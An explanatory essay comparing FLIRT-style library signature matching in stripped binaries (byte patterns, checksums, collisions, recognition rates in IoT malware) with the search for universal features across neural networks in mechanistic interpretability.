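# Library signature matching in binaries and the universality of features across neural networks

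## What do library signatures do, and what would their counterpart in a neural network be?

Library signature matching is a technique from software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. People do this to analyse malware, look for security holes and maintain old software whose source has been lost. A large part of most programs consists of ready-made library routines that thousands of other programs also contain. A signature is a compact description of one such routine. With a large enough collection of signatures, a tool can name the routines it recognises in an unknown program, which leaves the analyst less code to read.

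Neural networks pose a similar problem. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from them what computation the network carries out. Some of the parts they have identified in one network seem to turn up in others, so a catalogue of known parts might spare them work on each new network. But library code recurs because a tool copies it into many programs, whereas nothing is copied between separately trained networks, so a part recurs only if training arrives at it again.

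### From source code to stripped binary

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with comments and readable names for variables and functions (self-contained routines). A compiler translates this text into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and the resulting file is called a binary. The binary does not contain the comments, and a variable that the programmer called "price" becomes an unlabeled location in memory.

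Programmers rarely write all of a program's code themselves. To print text, open a file or compare two words, they call library functions, which are ready-made routines that come with the compiler or from a third party. A tool called the linker joins the programmer's compiled code to these routines, either dynamically or statically. In dynamic linking, the program file holds only a reference to the function, and the operating system loads the library when the program starts. The reference normally includes the function's name, which helps the analyst. In static linking, the linker copies the library's machine code into the program file, where it sits next to the programmer's own functions and looks just like them.

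Function names can still survive in a table that debugging tools use. The processor doesn't need this table, and software makers often delete it, or "strip" the binary, to save space or make analysis harder. An analyst who opens a stripped, statically linked binary sees a long list of functions, each with an address. The list doesn't show which functions the program's author wrote and which came from widely used libraries.

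Library functions in a binary can far outnumber the ones the programmer wrote. *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, Hex-Rays' documentation of a widely used signature system, gives the example of a "Hello, world!" program, which prints one line of text. When built with one well-known compiler, the binary contains 58 library functions and only one function that the programmer wrote, main. Without signatures, an analyst would have to search 59 nameless functions for main. Hex-Rays admits that the example is artificial, since real programs do more.

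Hex-Rays makes IDA, a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions. In 1996, Hex-Rays introduced a signature system called FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology) in IDA 3.6. Roughly, it compares the opening bytes of each function with stored patterns. Other tools have similar systems; Binary Ninja's *Applying Annotations*, for instance, covers signature libraries that match statically compiled functions. Analysts can skip the functions that signatures identify, and can also use them to understand other functions. Hex-Rays likens this to a crossword, in which every letter makes the next word easier to guess. For example, an unknown function is easier to understand if it calls three known ones that open, read and close a file.

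### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on its task. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

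Reading a network means finding out what its activations represent. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these neurons responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve at a particular angle. In general, a feature is taken to be a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so it need not correspond to a single neuron.

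A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector uses input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. This arrangement is directly visible in the weights between the layers.

The definition of a feature is less settled than these examples suggest. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, discusses several definitions in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). If a feature is a property that people can articulate, then features that people do not understand cannot exist by definition. If any function of the input counts, then an arbitrary mixture such as "car or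 cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah leans towards a vaguer definition, that features are the independent units into which a network's activations can be decomposed. That seems right, but it does not explain how to find the units.

Features are hard to find because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. The features interfere little with each other as long as they rarely occur together.

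Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Suppose that a layer's activations on some input form a list of numbers, x. The SAE has a dictionary with F entries, known as latents, and for each latent i it first computes how strongly that latent is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a latent can be fully off. This is the encoding step. Decoding then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions dᵢ, one for each latent, in the proportions just computed:

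x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Training minimises the difference between x̂ and x while penalising large values of fᵢ(x), which encourages the SAE to reconstruct each input from few active latents. The dictionaries are much larger than the layers they describe. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used 24,576 latents for activations of 768 numbers. A latent is only a candidate feature, and someone still has to examine the inputs that activate it and decide what, if anything, it represents. Because x̂ only approximates x, the dictionary also fails to capture part of the activations.

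### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are their basic units and correspond to directions, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents its three claims about neural networks as speculation. It models them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims still stand, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The paper's evidence for universality, which it calls anecdotal, is that a couple of simple visual features, such as curve detectors, appeared in several image networks. It suggests that the hypothesis is true but leaves open whether those features are the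 rule or the exception.

Much of research strategy depends on how universal features are. If universality held in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and hope that those stopped changing every year. Between these extremes, some findings would carry over to other models and others would have to be made again. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) expresses a more modest hope, that each universal feature researchers identify gives them "a stable foothold" in models that do not exist yet.

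### Networks as compiled programs

The comparison between networks and binaries is older than the idea of a feature library, and interpretability researchers have used it mostly to explain their aims. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) likened a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to registers or variables. A reverse engineer has to invent names for the values in a program's registers to keep track of them, and the paper suggested that an image of what excites a neuron serves as such a name. Later that year, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their work on language models to turning complicated binaries back into readable source code.

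Olah's note of 2022 took the comparison furthest. He set out these correspondences:

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah argues that nobody can understand a large program by trying every input, because there are too many. Reverse engineers succeed anyway, since the code is a finite description of everything the program does. A network's parameters are a finite description too. But an instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, so reverse engineers have to divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Olah reasons that interpretability researchers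 likewise have to divide activations into features, and he thinks this is arguably the central task of the field.

Olah's table doesn't include libraries, but they are easy to add. A library function would correspond to a feature or circuit that recurs across networks, its signature to a stored description by which researchers could recognise it in a new network, and the library's manual to what they had learned about it in the old one. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed something similar in December 2022, after a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, he suggested taking a small model apart, distilling the "fingerprints" of a behaviour from it and scanning a real network for them, though he added that a match would be non-rigorous evidence. Magin, who works on automated reverse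 engineering, commented that the notes understate how much reverse engineers depend on their tools. In his view, modern reverse engineering is only feasible because decades of tooling handle whatever people already know how to automate.

The comparison is literally true in one setting. Tracr is a compiler that turns programs in a small language, RASP, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* trains a second model to translate such weights back into RASP code. The weights of an ordinary network have no original source code to recover. When two binaries contain the same library function, both copies descend from one original, and comparing their bytes can establish that. Two trained networks have no common original for a shared feature, and even their raw numbers are not comparable. Elhage and colleagues point out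 that one can rotate a transformer's main internal representation and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, which changes the weights but leaves the behaviour exactly the same. So a direction copied out of one network has no meaning by itself in another.

### Four conditions for a useful library

Library signatures save analysts work because the entries stay the same, there is a reliable test for a match, the entries cover a large share of the program, and what people know about an entry still holds in a new program. A catalogue of neural network features would need the same four properties to save researchers similar work.

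Library signatures are stable because the library's maker compiles a function and linkers copy the result. The copies differ only in variant bytes, such as parts of addresses, which the matching ignores. This stability has limits. Analysts can use Hex-Rays' *Makesig*, a plugin for IDA, to turn functions they have already worked out into signatures and apply them to the next release of the same program, but only if the compiler settings have not changed too much. The counterpart in a neural network would be a feature that forms again under a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), and preferably also with other data or at another size. Because SAEs also start from random values, the feature would have to appear again in a second SAE trained on the same network.

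FLIRT's designers decided that a wrong name is worse than a missing one. This seems sensible, because an analyst who trusts a wrong name will probably not look at that function again. The match test therefore leaves some functions unnamed. A routine that only returns zero would match in many places, and some library functions have different names but identical code, which is called a collision. A similar problem arises in neural networks. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which would be active on many of the same pictures without being the same feature. A test based only on whether two features are active together could easily pair them.

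Coverage is the share of a program or network that the recognised items account for. Hex-Rays says that library functions make up 50% of real programs on average, and sometimes as much as 95% of the functions a program calls. These are the vendor's own figures for C and C++ programs of the 1990s, but a tool that names even half of a program is useful. Verification requires more coverage. Olah's example from 2023 is showing that a trained system will never lie, which is a claim about all of its behaviour. He suggests, very tentatively, that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate when making such a claim. Any part left unidentified could contain the cause of the behaviour that the verifier wants to rule out, so the size of that part limits what anyone can promise about the system.

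In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda, who by then led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said he no longer hoped for full reverse engineering. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

In software, knowledge about a function nearly always carries over from one program to another. FLIRT supplies only the function's name and perhaps a comment, but the name is enough because a manual describes the function's arguments and behaviour, and the same instructions do the same thing in the new program as in the old one. Knowledge about a feature might not carry over, because the feature could respond to the same inputs in two networks but feed into quite different later computations. When Olah and colleagues made their case for curve detectors, they therefore examined the images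 that activate the detectors, the weights that build them from earlier neurons, and the later features that use them. If a catalogue entry listed only the activating images, a researcher would have to repeat the rest of that work in every new network.

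## How does a FLIRT signature recognise a library function?

FLIRT finds copies of library functions in an unknown program without having the libraries themselves. When Hex-Rays developed it for IDA 3.6 in 1996, it could not ship the libraries with the disassembler because of copyright and their size. All versions of every compiler maker's libraries would have filled tens of gigabytes, and users at the time could not spare hundreds of megabytes for a disassembler. So Hex-Rays reduced each function to a short description, and IDA checks at every byte of a program whether one of these functions could start there.

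The signature file format has since reached version 11, but the core matching method has not changed since 1996. IDA compares a function's opening bytes with stored patterns, then a checksum of the bytes that follow. If several library functions pass both tests, it checks one further byte or the name of a function that they call, though this still can't distinguish some functions.

### The first 32 bytes

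Each function in a signature file has a pattern made of its first 32 bytes, with the variant bytes masked. Variant bytes exist because the compiler translates a library function before anyone knows where the functions it calls will be in memory. The compiler writes zeros where the addresses should go and lists these locations in a table. The linker fills in most of the addresses when it builds a program, and the operating system fills in the others when it loads the program.

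For example, a call to the memory routine _farmalloc consists of the byte 9A, which is the call instruction, followed by four bytes for the address. (Programmers write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF.) The 9A comes from the library, while the address depends on the program.

Some linkers also change bytes that should stay the same. They replace the five-byte call just described with three shorter instructions of the same total length. The program runs as before, but a byte-by-byte comparison with the library would fail at the 9A. Several of Hex-Rays' sample patterns contain exactly five masked bytes in a row, so the signatures apparently mask the whole call in such cases.

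Variant bytes also prevent FLIRT from storing just a checksum of each function, since one changed address would change the checksum. If functions had no variant bytes, storing each one's name, length and checksum would be enough.

### Patterns in a tree

Many functions start with the same instructions, because a compiler sets up each function's working memory in much the same way. Hex-Rays gives four examples from a library for MS-DOS, whose patterns begin as follows:

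| Function | First eight bytes |
|---|---|
| _registerbgidriver | 55 8B EC 0E FF 76 04 .. |
| _biosdisk | 55 8B EC 1E 07 8A 66 04 |
| _setdta | 55 8B EC 1E B4 1A C5 56 |
| _findfirst | 55 8B EC 1E B4 2F CD 21 |

The two dots stand for a masked byte. A signature file stores these four patterns as a tree. The root holds 55 8B EC, which all four functions share. One branch starts with 0E and leads only to _registerbgidriver. The other starts with 1E and splits again, into 07 for _biosdisk and B4 for _setdta and _findfirst, which differ at the next byte.

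The tree saves space because it stores shared bytes only once. It also saves time because if the fourth byte of an unknown function is 0E, IDA can skip everything under 1E. The number of comparisons grows logarithmically with the number of functions, so doubling the library adds a roughly constant number.

### What a 16-bit checksum can rule out

Hex-Rays did not think it wise to name a function on the strength of 32 bytes, because real libraries contain functions that start identically and differ later. The documentation works through four such pairs of C functions, and each pair needs a different treatment:

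| Functions | Bytes in the checksum | Checksum | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| _chmod, _access | 20 and 18 | 5F33 and 9A62 | the checksum |
| _tolower, _toupper | 3 | 41CB for both | one later byte |
| _strupr, _strlwr | 4 | D19F for both | the function they call |
| _remove, _unlink | 0 | none | nothing |

The checksum is a CRC16, a 16-bit cyclic redundancy check. It treats a run of bytes as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the remainder. FLIRT computes the checksum from byte 33 until it reaches the next variant byte. The length of this run differs between functions, so the signature file has to record it along with the checksum.

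_chmod changes a file's access permissions and _access checks them. When IDA finds a function whose opening bytes match both, it can compare the checksum of bytes 33 to 52 with 5F33, and then the checksum of bytes 33 to 50 with 9A62. An open-source program for applying FLIRT signatures, whose code is on Docs.rs, also tests the pattern before the CRC16 and rejects the function if either test fails.

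If the checksums differ, the bytes must differ, since the same bytes always leave the same remainder. Different bytes can also share a checksum, because 16 bits allow only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values and there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible runs of 20 bytes, so on average 2¹⁴⁴ runs share each value. If the checksums of unrelated code behave like random numbers, a function that opens like _chmod and then continues differently has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the checksum, or about 0.0015%.

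This is a small risk only because the 32-byte pattern comes first. Hex-Rays' signature file for version 2 of MFC, a Microsoft library for Windows programs, contained 33,634 function names. Suppose that the checksum were the only test and that IDA compared an unrelated function with every entry. On average it would find 33,634 / 65,536 ≈ 0.51 accidental matches, and the chance of at least one would be

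1 − (1 − 1/65,536)³³⁶³⁴ ≈ 40%.

Some of the library's own functions would also share a checksum by accident, about 8,600 pairs out of 566 million. In the tree, the checksum only has to separate functions that have the same 32-byte pattern. Even ten functions with the same pattern would form only 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shared a checksum by accident would be about 45 in 65,536, or 1 in 1,456.

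The checksum starts at byte 33 and stops at the next variant byte, so it helps little when there are few bytes to check. If byte 33 is itself variant, the checksum covers nothing, though Hex-Rays says this is rare in practice. A programmer's modified copy of _chmod would still pass if the first change came after byte 52.

### Functions with the same checksum

_tolower and _toupper convert a single letter to lower or upper case. Only three bytes separate the end of their pattern from the next variant byte, and these are the same in both functions, so a longer checksum would not have helped. FLIRT then looks for a later position where all the tied functions have different bytes. For these two, that position is 12 bytes after the end of the checksummed part, where _tolower has 00 and _toupper has FF. The signature file stores the position and the two values.

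_strupr and _strlwr do the same for a whole string of text. Their fixed bytes are all identical, because they differ only in that one calls _toupper and the other _tolower, and the address of the called function is variant. FLIRT therefore stores the name of the function each should call and where the call occurs. In the unknown program, IDA follows the address at that place and checks the name of the function it finds there.

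This works only if that function already has a name. IDA may well reach _strupr before it has recognised _toupper, and then it leaves the decision for a later pass. Only a few places in a program need this. If IDA never recognises _toupper, _strupr stays unnamed too, so one failure can cause others further up the call chain.

Hex-Rays' *FLAIR match indecision* explains what happens then with a newer example. (FLAIR is the company's toolkit for making signatures.) Two functions, _test and _smuk, are each 21 bytes long, and eight of the bytes are variant. The other 13 are identical, and the functions differ only in that _test calls _my_fun0 and _smuk calls _my_fun1. If IDA finds neither name at the expected place, it reports a problem and doesn't choose between the functions. The analyst can then examine the called function, name it by hand and apply the signature again. An analyst who finds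 this tedious can build the signature file without the references, but then _test and _smuk collide.

References matter most for functions that do little except pass control to another function. Their code is just a call followed by a return, or a single jump, so only the destination distinguishes them. The libraries of one Borland compiler for OS/2 contained 20 such calls, some in important functions such as read() and write().

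References don't help distinguish _remove from _unlink either. Both functions delete a file, have identical fixed bytes, call the same function, and end after 24 bytes, which leaves nothing for a checksum to cover. Hex-Rays found such collisions surprisingly often in standard libraries, especially C++ ones. It wrote in 1996 that only artificial intelligence could resolve them and left that to the future. Hex-Rays' *2026 product direction priorities* describes a planned "Knowledge Engine" that would combine signatures with hashes and vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar code close together. But two identical functions would presumably get identical embeddings, so telling them apart would require information from the surrounding program.

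It may not matter much which of the two names the analyst sees. Two functions with the same instructions that call the same functions do the same thing, so an analyst who reads _remove where the programmer wrote _unlink is still right that the program deletes a file. The name could mislead the analyst about the programmer's purpose, especially for trivial functions, which can have the same code for unrelated reasons.

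### Why a missing name is better than a wrong one

Hex-Rays's stated priority is that "it is better not to recognize than to recognize wrongly." One reason is that FLIRT uses references between functions to identify them, so one wrong match can cause another. If IDA mistook _tolower for _toupper, it would then label _strlwr as _strupr, and the analyst would conclude that the program converts text to upper case. A missing name can only lead to more missing names, which the analyst can see.

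Because of this priority, FLIRT has especially strict rules for short functions. If a short function refers to an external name, the signature must include that reference, even though this lowers the chance of recognising the function. The signature file omits functions shorter than four bytes that have no such reference. This excludes the shortest routines that only return zero, which took three bytes on the processors of the time.

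The four-byte rule doesn't exclude every function that FLIRT should not try to recognise. Hex-Rays' example of such a function also returns zero, but it saves and restores a register first, which makes it seven bytes long. Presumably the person who makes the signature file has to remove it.

Longer functions may depend on short ones, as _strlwr depends on _tolower, so FLIRT does not skip all short functions, though that would be simpler. Hex-Rays made an exception for the functions declared in the C header ctype.h, which check whether a character is a letter, a digit and so on. They are short and refer to a table of character types rather than to another function, so the signature file stores a checksum of the table. When Hex-Rays tried FLIRT on the "Hello, world!" program, the only function FLIRT failed to name consisted of a single jump.

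### Identifying the compiler first

A program usually starts with code that the compiler adds to prepare memory and other resources before calling main. This startup code differs between compilers, so IDA uses it to identify which compiler built the program. IDA applies a special startup signature file to the program's entry point (for example, exe.sig for MS-DOS programs, and lx.sig or ne.sig for OS/2), then uses the result to choose the signature file for the rest of the program.

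This narrows the candidates, which reduces accidental matches. If IDA searched the similarly sized files of ten compilers at once, an unrelated function would have about ten times as many chances to match something. Hex-Rays put the functions from all versions of a compiler in a single file, along with the variants for the different ways programs of that era addressed memory.

The startup code also leads to main, where the analyst normally wants to begin. The route depends on the compiler and the type of program, so each signature file includes its own instructions for finding main. In 1996, Hex-Rays had not yet managed to automate writing these instructions.

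Hex-Rays' *libfuncs.hpp*, a source file for people who write extensions to IDA 9.2, shows that the header of a current signature file also has fields restricting its use by processor, program format and operating system. None of this identifies the third-party libraries the programmer added. For such cases, Hex-Rays' *Overview* recommends IDA Feeds, which tries many signature files on the program and lists the ones that match. The analyst can then apply these in bulk.

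### How signature files are made

Signature files are made in two stages. First, a parser reads a compiled library and writes a pattern file, a text file that lists each function's pattern, checksum, length, name and any references. A program called sigmake then turns one or more pattern files into a signature file. Because the stages are separate, a new library format requires only a new parser. Hex-Rays' *Generate FLIRT signatures from libraries* lists several parsers, including pelf for the ELF format, common on Linux, and pcf for the COFF format, common on Windows.

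If sigmake can't tell some functions apart, it reports a collision and writes them in groups to an exclusion file. A person then edits this file to choose which functions to keep and runs sigmake again. Hex-Rays describes the choice as very easy. In *Plugin focus*, Unterbrink shows a run with 503 leaves (end points of the tree) and one collision. He adds that sigmake can handle collisions automatically if the user deletes only the comment lines at the top of the exclusion file.

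The finished signature files are small. The MFC file took up 2.5 MB, or 700 KB after compression, which is about 21 compressed bytes per function. Hex-Rays estimates that names account for about 95% of a signature file. If that holds for the MFC file, everything else takes about 4 bytes per function before compression, compared with 32 for a pattern that shares no bytes with its neighbours. Either the tree saves a lot of space or the 95% estimate is rough.

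Hex-Rays also says that a signature file contains no bytes from the original library except the names, which would settle the copyright problem. This is hard to take literally, because Hex-Rays mentions in the same passage that the file stores the values of individual bytes. The file does leave out most of each longer function, so nobody could reconstruct the library from it.

The library that goes into the parser has to contain the same machine code as the program under analysis. Unterbrink, a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos, made signatures for Nim, a programming language that some malware authors use, by compiling its standard library on its own. With these signatures, IDA recognised far too few functions in a small test program. The signature file included the function that prints text, but the compiler had produced slightly different code for it in the test program.

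To get around this, Unterbrink wrote a script that finds the functions in about a dozen of Nim's library files and generates a program that calls each one. The program does nothing useful, but the compiler has to translate the functions as it would for a normal program, and he could make working signatures from the result. Writing the part that parses Nim's function declarations took him more than a week.

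The Makesig plugin works from a binary that analysts have already examined, so it doesn't need the library. According to Hex-Rays' *Generate FLIRT signatures from analyzed binaries (Makesig)*, it normally skips functions that still have an automatic name such as "sub_" followed by an address. It can also turn a selected range of bytes into a signature, which is useful for code that isn't a complete function.

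### Signatures for Go and Rust

The original FLIRT covered only C and C++. Programs in newer languages such as Go and Rust also contain a lot of library code, and their compilers and libraries are released so often that signature makers have to keep producing new signatures. Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0* announced thousands of additional signatures, including a set for the stable versions of Go from 1.10 to 1.23. For Rust, Hex-Rays added a feature to IDA Feeds in version 9.1 that detects a binary's Rust version and makes signatures for that version.

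Hex-Rays now distributes these signatures in a bundle with updates for older compilers. *FLIRT Signature Bundle* says that the company releases it separately from IDA, whenever a new compiler, language or library appears. Analysts no longer have to wait for the next version of IDA to get new signatures, but the matching method is the same.

### FLIRT 2.0

Older FLIRT signatures name only the function they match. In FLIRT 2.0, version 11 of the signature format also records what that function refers to, so IDA can name other functions and data in the program. For example, if a library function reads from a table, the variant bytes at that point in the program contain the table's actual address. FLIRT has to ignore those bytes while it looks for a match, but IDA can then follow the address and name the table. IDA also names global variables and strings this way. The original FLIRT ignored all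 three kinds of data.

A helper function that is too short or too common to have its own signature can also get a name if a recognised function calls it. With _strupr, IDA had to identify the called function before it could name the caller, but FLIRT 2.0 can also work from the caller to the function it calls. This does not break a tie between _strupr and _strlwr, because IDA can't choose a name for the called function until it has identified which of the two is calling it. A wrong match could also do more damage than before if IDA gave wrong names to everything the function refers to, so the old preference for missing names over wrong ones seems even more important.

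On processors such as ARM and RISC-V, instructions often pack part of an address into the same byte as part of the instruction code, so masking whole bytes would hide fixed bits along with the variable ones. With the new format, the parsers for these processors now record the differences bit by bit, which presumably preserves more of each pattern.

FLIRT 2.0 is very new. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.3 Beta* listed it among the highlights, although the new signatures were not ready for the first beta. The *Overview* now dates it to IDA 9.5. The build number in *IDA 9.4* suggests that version 9.4 dates from July 2026, and Hex-Rays has since announced the release of 9.5.

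It also requires new signature files. The files that come with IDA for Microsoft's current C and C++ libraries and for glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, already contain the references. Older files still work but name only the functions they match. The zipsig program can convert them to version 11, but it cannot add references that the old files never recorded, so anyone who wants those has to regenerate the signatures from the library.

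## How much of a program do signatures identify, and what do they miss?

How much reading signatures save an analyst depends on how much of the program is library code and how much of that code the signatures match. If 90% of a program's functions come from libraries and signatures identify 95% of those, the analyst has 14.5% of the functions left to read. Almost a third of these are library functions that the signatures missed.

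### The share of library code

Hex-Rays' estimate that library functions make up half of a program on average is the company's own. Cozzi (2020), in *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware*, provides an independent measure. Cozzi compiled 222 open-source Linux programs with static linking and had the linker list which functions came from libraries. The rest is user code, meaning the program's own functions:

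| Programs | Functions per program | Share of user code |
|---|---|---|
| vim, a text editor | 6,503 | 77% |
| Python | 6,653 | 74% |
| busybox, a bundle of Unix commands | 4,703 | 37% |
| Mirai, malware for connected devices | 588 to 589 | 13% |
| coreutils, 107 basic tools | 865 to 1,530 | 3% to 11% |
| OpenSSH, 8 remote login programs | 1,388 to 6,538 | 1% to 8% |
| radare2, 11 reverse engineering tools | 2,355 to 17,313 | 0.3% to 5% |

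Library code made up from 23% to more than 99% of the functions in these programs, and well over half in most of them, so an average is a poor estimate for any particular program. But a signature collection wouldn't contain all of that code. The developers of radare2, for example, wrote most of the libraries that its tools share, and someone analysing radare2 would presumably want to read those.

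Newer languages can increase the share considerably. In 2025, Microsoft released RIFT, a tool for finding the attacker's own code in malware written in Rust. To illustrate the problem, Microsoft compiled C++ and Rust versions of a program that downloads data from a website and saves it to a file, both with default settings. IDA found fewer than 100 functions in the C++ version, which was under 20 KB, and almost 10,000 in the Rust version, which was over 3 MB.

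This comparison exaggerates the difference between the languages, because the C++ version was dynamically linked, which left most of its library code outside the file. It still fairly represents what an analyst faces, since Rust programs normally include their libraries. Even if signatures named 97% of the functions in the Rust version, about 300 would remain unnamed, probably far more than the programmer wrote.

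### Recognition rates in malware

To measure a recognition rate, researchers need programs whose function names they already know. *stelftools* (Akabane, Okamoto and Kawakoya, 2023) uses malware for Internet of Things devices, such as routers and cameras, collected with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. Malware writers strip the function names from most such programs, but 150 of the samples still had them. The researchers' tool, also called stelftools, identified 25,409 of the 26,128 library functions in these samples, or about 97%, leaving an average of about five unidentified per sample.

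FLIRT and BinDiff, a tool that compares two binaries, both had lower rates on the same samples. But stelftools' developers ran the comparison themselves, on the kind of program they had built their tool for, so FLIRT might do better elsewhere. Stelftools did somewhat worse on the larger YNU dataset, where it identified 1,319,823 of 1,409,929 library functions (93.6%) in 7,140 unstripped samples.

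Like FLIRT, Stelftools starts with byte patterns that mask the variant bytes. These patterns work poorly for very short functions. In one library, the function random consists of a single jump, so its pattern is the byte E9 followed by four masked bytes, which would match any jump of that form. Stelftools therefore looks for long functions first and excludes the bytes they occupy from later searches. It also discards a match if no other code calls or jumps to its address.

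Pattern matching can leave a function with more than one possible name. Akabane, Kawakoya and colleagues (2021) report in *Identifying Library Function Names Based on Function Dependencies and Linking Ordering* that it gave a single name to 91.7% of library functions and several candidates to the other 8.3%. Their two further tests raised the share with a single name to 99.8%.

The first test uses call relations. On 32-bit Intel processors, the network functions send and recv are both 32 bytes long and differ only in the address of the function they call. In the library file, send calls sendto and recv calls recvfrom, so if the unknown function calls an address that stelftools has already identified as sendto, it must be send. FLIRT distinguishes _strupr from _strlwr in much the same way.

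The other test relies on linking order, because a linker tends to put library functions in the same order in every program. The researchers build a dummy program that calls the functions in question and read the order from it, for example listen, recv, recvfrom, send, sendto, socket. If the malware contains one ambiguous function between listen and recvfrom and another between recvfrom and sendto, the first is recv and the second is send. This evidence doesn't come from the function's code, so it might even separate _remove from _unlink, which FLIRT cannot do, as long as the program contains both.

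### Few toolchains

Signatures work well on malware, even though its authors can use any compiler. The machine code of a library function depends on the toolchain, the combination of compiler, assembler, linker and libraries that built it. Stelftools has patterns for more than 700 toolchains, but patterns for a handful would be enough for most IoT malware.

In *Identification of toolchains used to build IoT malware with statically linked libraries*, Akabane and Okamoto (2021) examined 3,991 samples that their honeypots had collected between 2017 and 2020. They counted a toolchain as identified only if its patterns matched every library function in the sample, because they reasoned that the wrong toolchain always leaves some functions unmatched. By this standard they identified the toolchain of every sample. The samples came from only 14 toolchains, and 96% were built with one of them, Firmware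 Linux 0.9.6.

The likely reason is that the installation guide published with Mirai's source code used this toolchain, and people who built their own versions of the malware followed the guide. Firmware Linux 0.9.6 dates from April 2009, so signatures made that year would still have matched most of the malware the honeypots collected a decade later.

The larger YNU dataset shows a similar concentration. Firmware Linux 0.9.6 accounted for 37,758 of about 42,000 stripped samples, or roughly 90%. Among the 7,140 unstripped samples, its successor, Aboriginal Linux 1.2.0, was slightly more common, and the two toolchains together accounted for 95%.

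All of this, including the recognition rates, depends on the habits of one group of programmers. Stelftools reached a recognition rate of 93.6% on 7,140 samples, and the researchers had patterns for the right toolchain for every sample. The rate would presumably be lower, perhaps much lower, for a program built with a toolchain missing from the collection.

An analyst who doesn't know the toolchain can try many sets of signatures in turn, which stelftools has an option for, or identify the C library first. *Identifying runtime libraries in statically linked linux binaries* (Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, 2025) presents MANTILLA, a system that compares a program's functions with labelled examples and chooses the library by majority vote. It uses properties that exist on every processor, such as a function's size and the number of paths through it. It correctly identified which of three C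 libraries a program used for 94.4% of a set of standard programming tools and 95.5% of a set of IoT malware. This reduces the number of signature sets worth trying, although it doesn't name any functions.

### Finding the boundary without signatures

Cozzi thought it was hard to build collections of function signatures for embedded devices, because these devices use so many different libraries and toolchains. Akabane and Okamoto's results suggest that this is less of a problem for the malware in circulation than for embedded software in general. But Cozzi's alternative, a tool called BinCut, also works on libraries nobody has seen before. It looks for the point in the file where user code ends and library code begins, without naming individual functions.

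Functions from the same module usually sit next to each other in the file and mostly call each other, and BinCut uses this to look for boundaries between modules. IDA first finds the functions and the calls between them. BinCut then builds a square table with one row and one column for each function, in order of address, and puts a 1 wherever the function in the row calls the function in the column. Calls within a module form a dense square on the table's diagonal, while the areas for calls between modules are mostly empty. BinCut finds the largest empty area with a corner on the diagonal and treats that corner as a possible boundary, or cut point. It then repeats the search on either side of the cut.

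This produces many cut points, some of which separate one library from another. BinCut has four rules for choosing among them:

- take the cut point with the largest empty area
- take the one closest to the function main, which is almost certainly user code, and ignore cut points with small empty areas
- take the one closest to main from only the first two rounds of the search
- look for a change in how heavily the code uses global variables, since user code and libraries often differ in this.

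Cozzi measured the error as the number of functions between the proposed boundary and the real one. For the 222 open-source programs, the error averaged about 72 functions, or 1.43% of the program, and BinCut found the exact boundary in 13 of them. For 11,471 malware samples, it averaged about one function, or 0.29%, and 37% of the boundaries were exact. The malware was easier because it mostly linked only one or two libraries.

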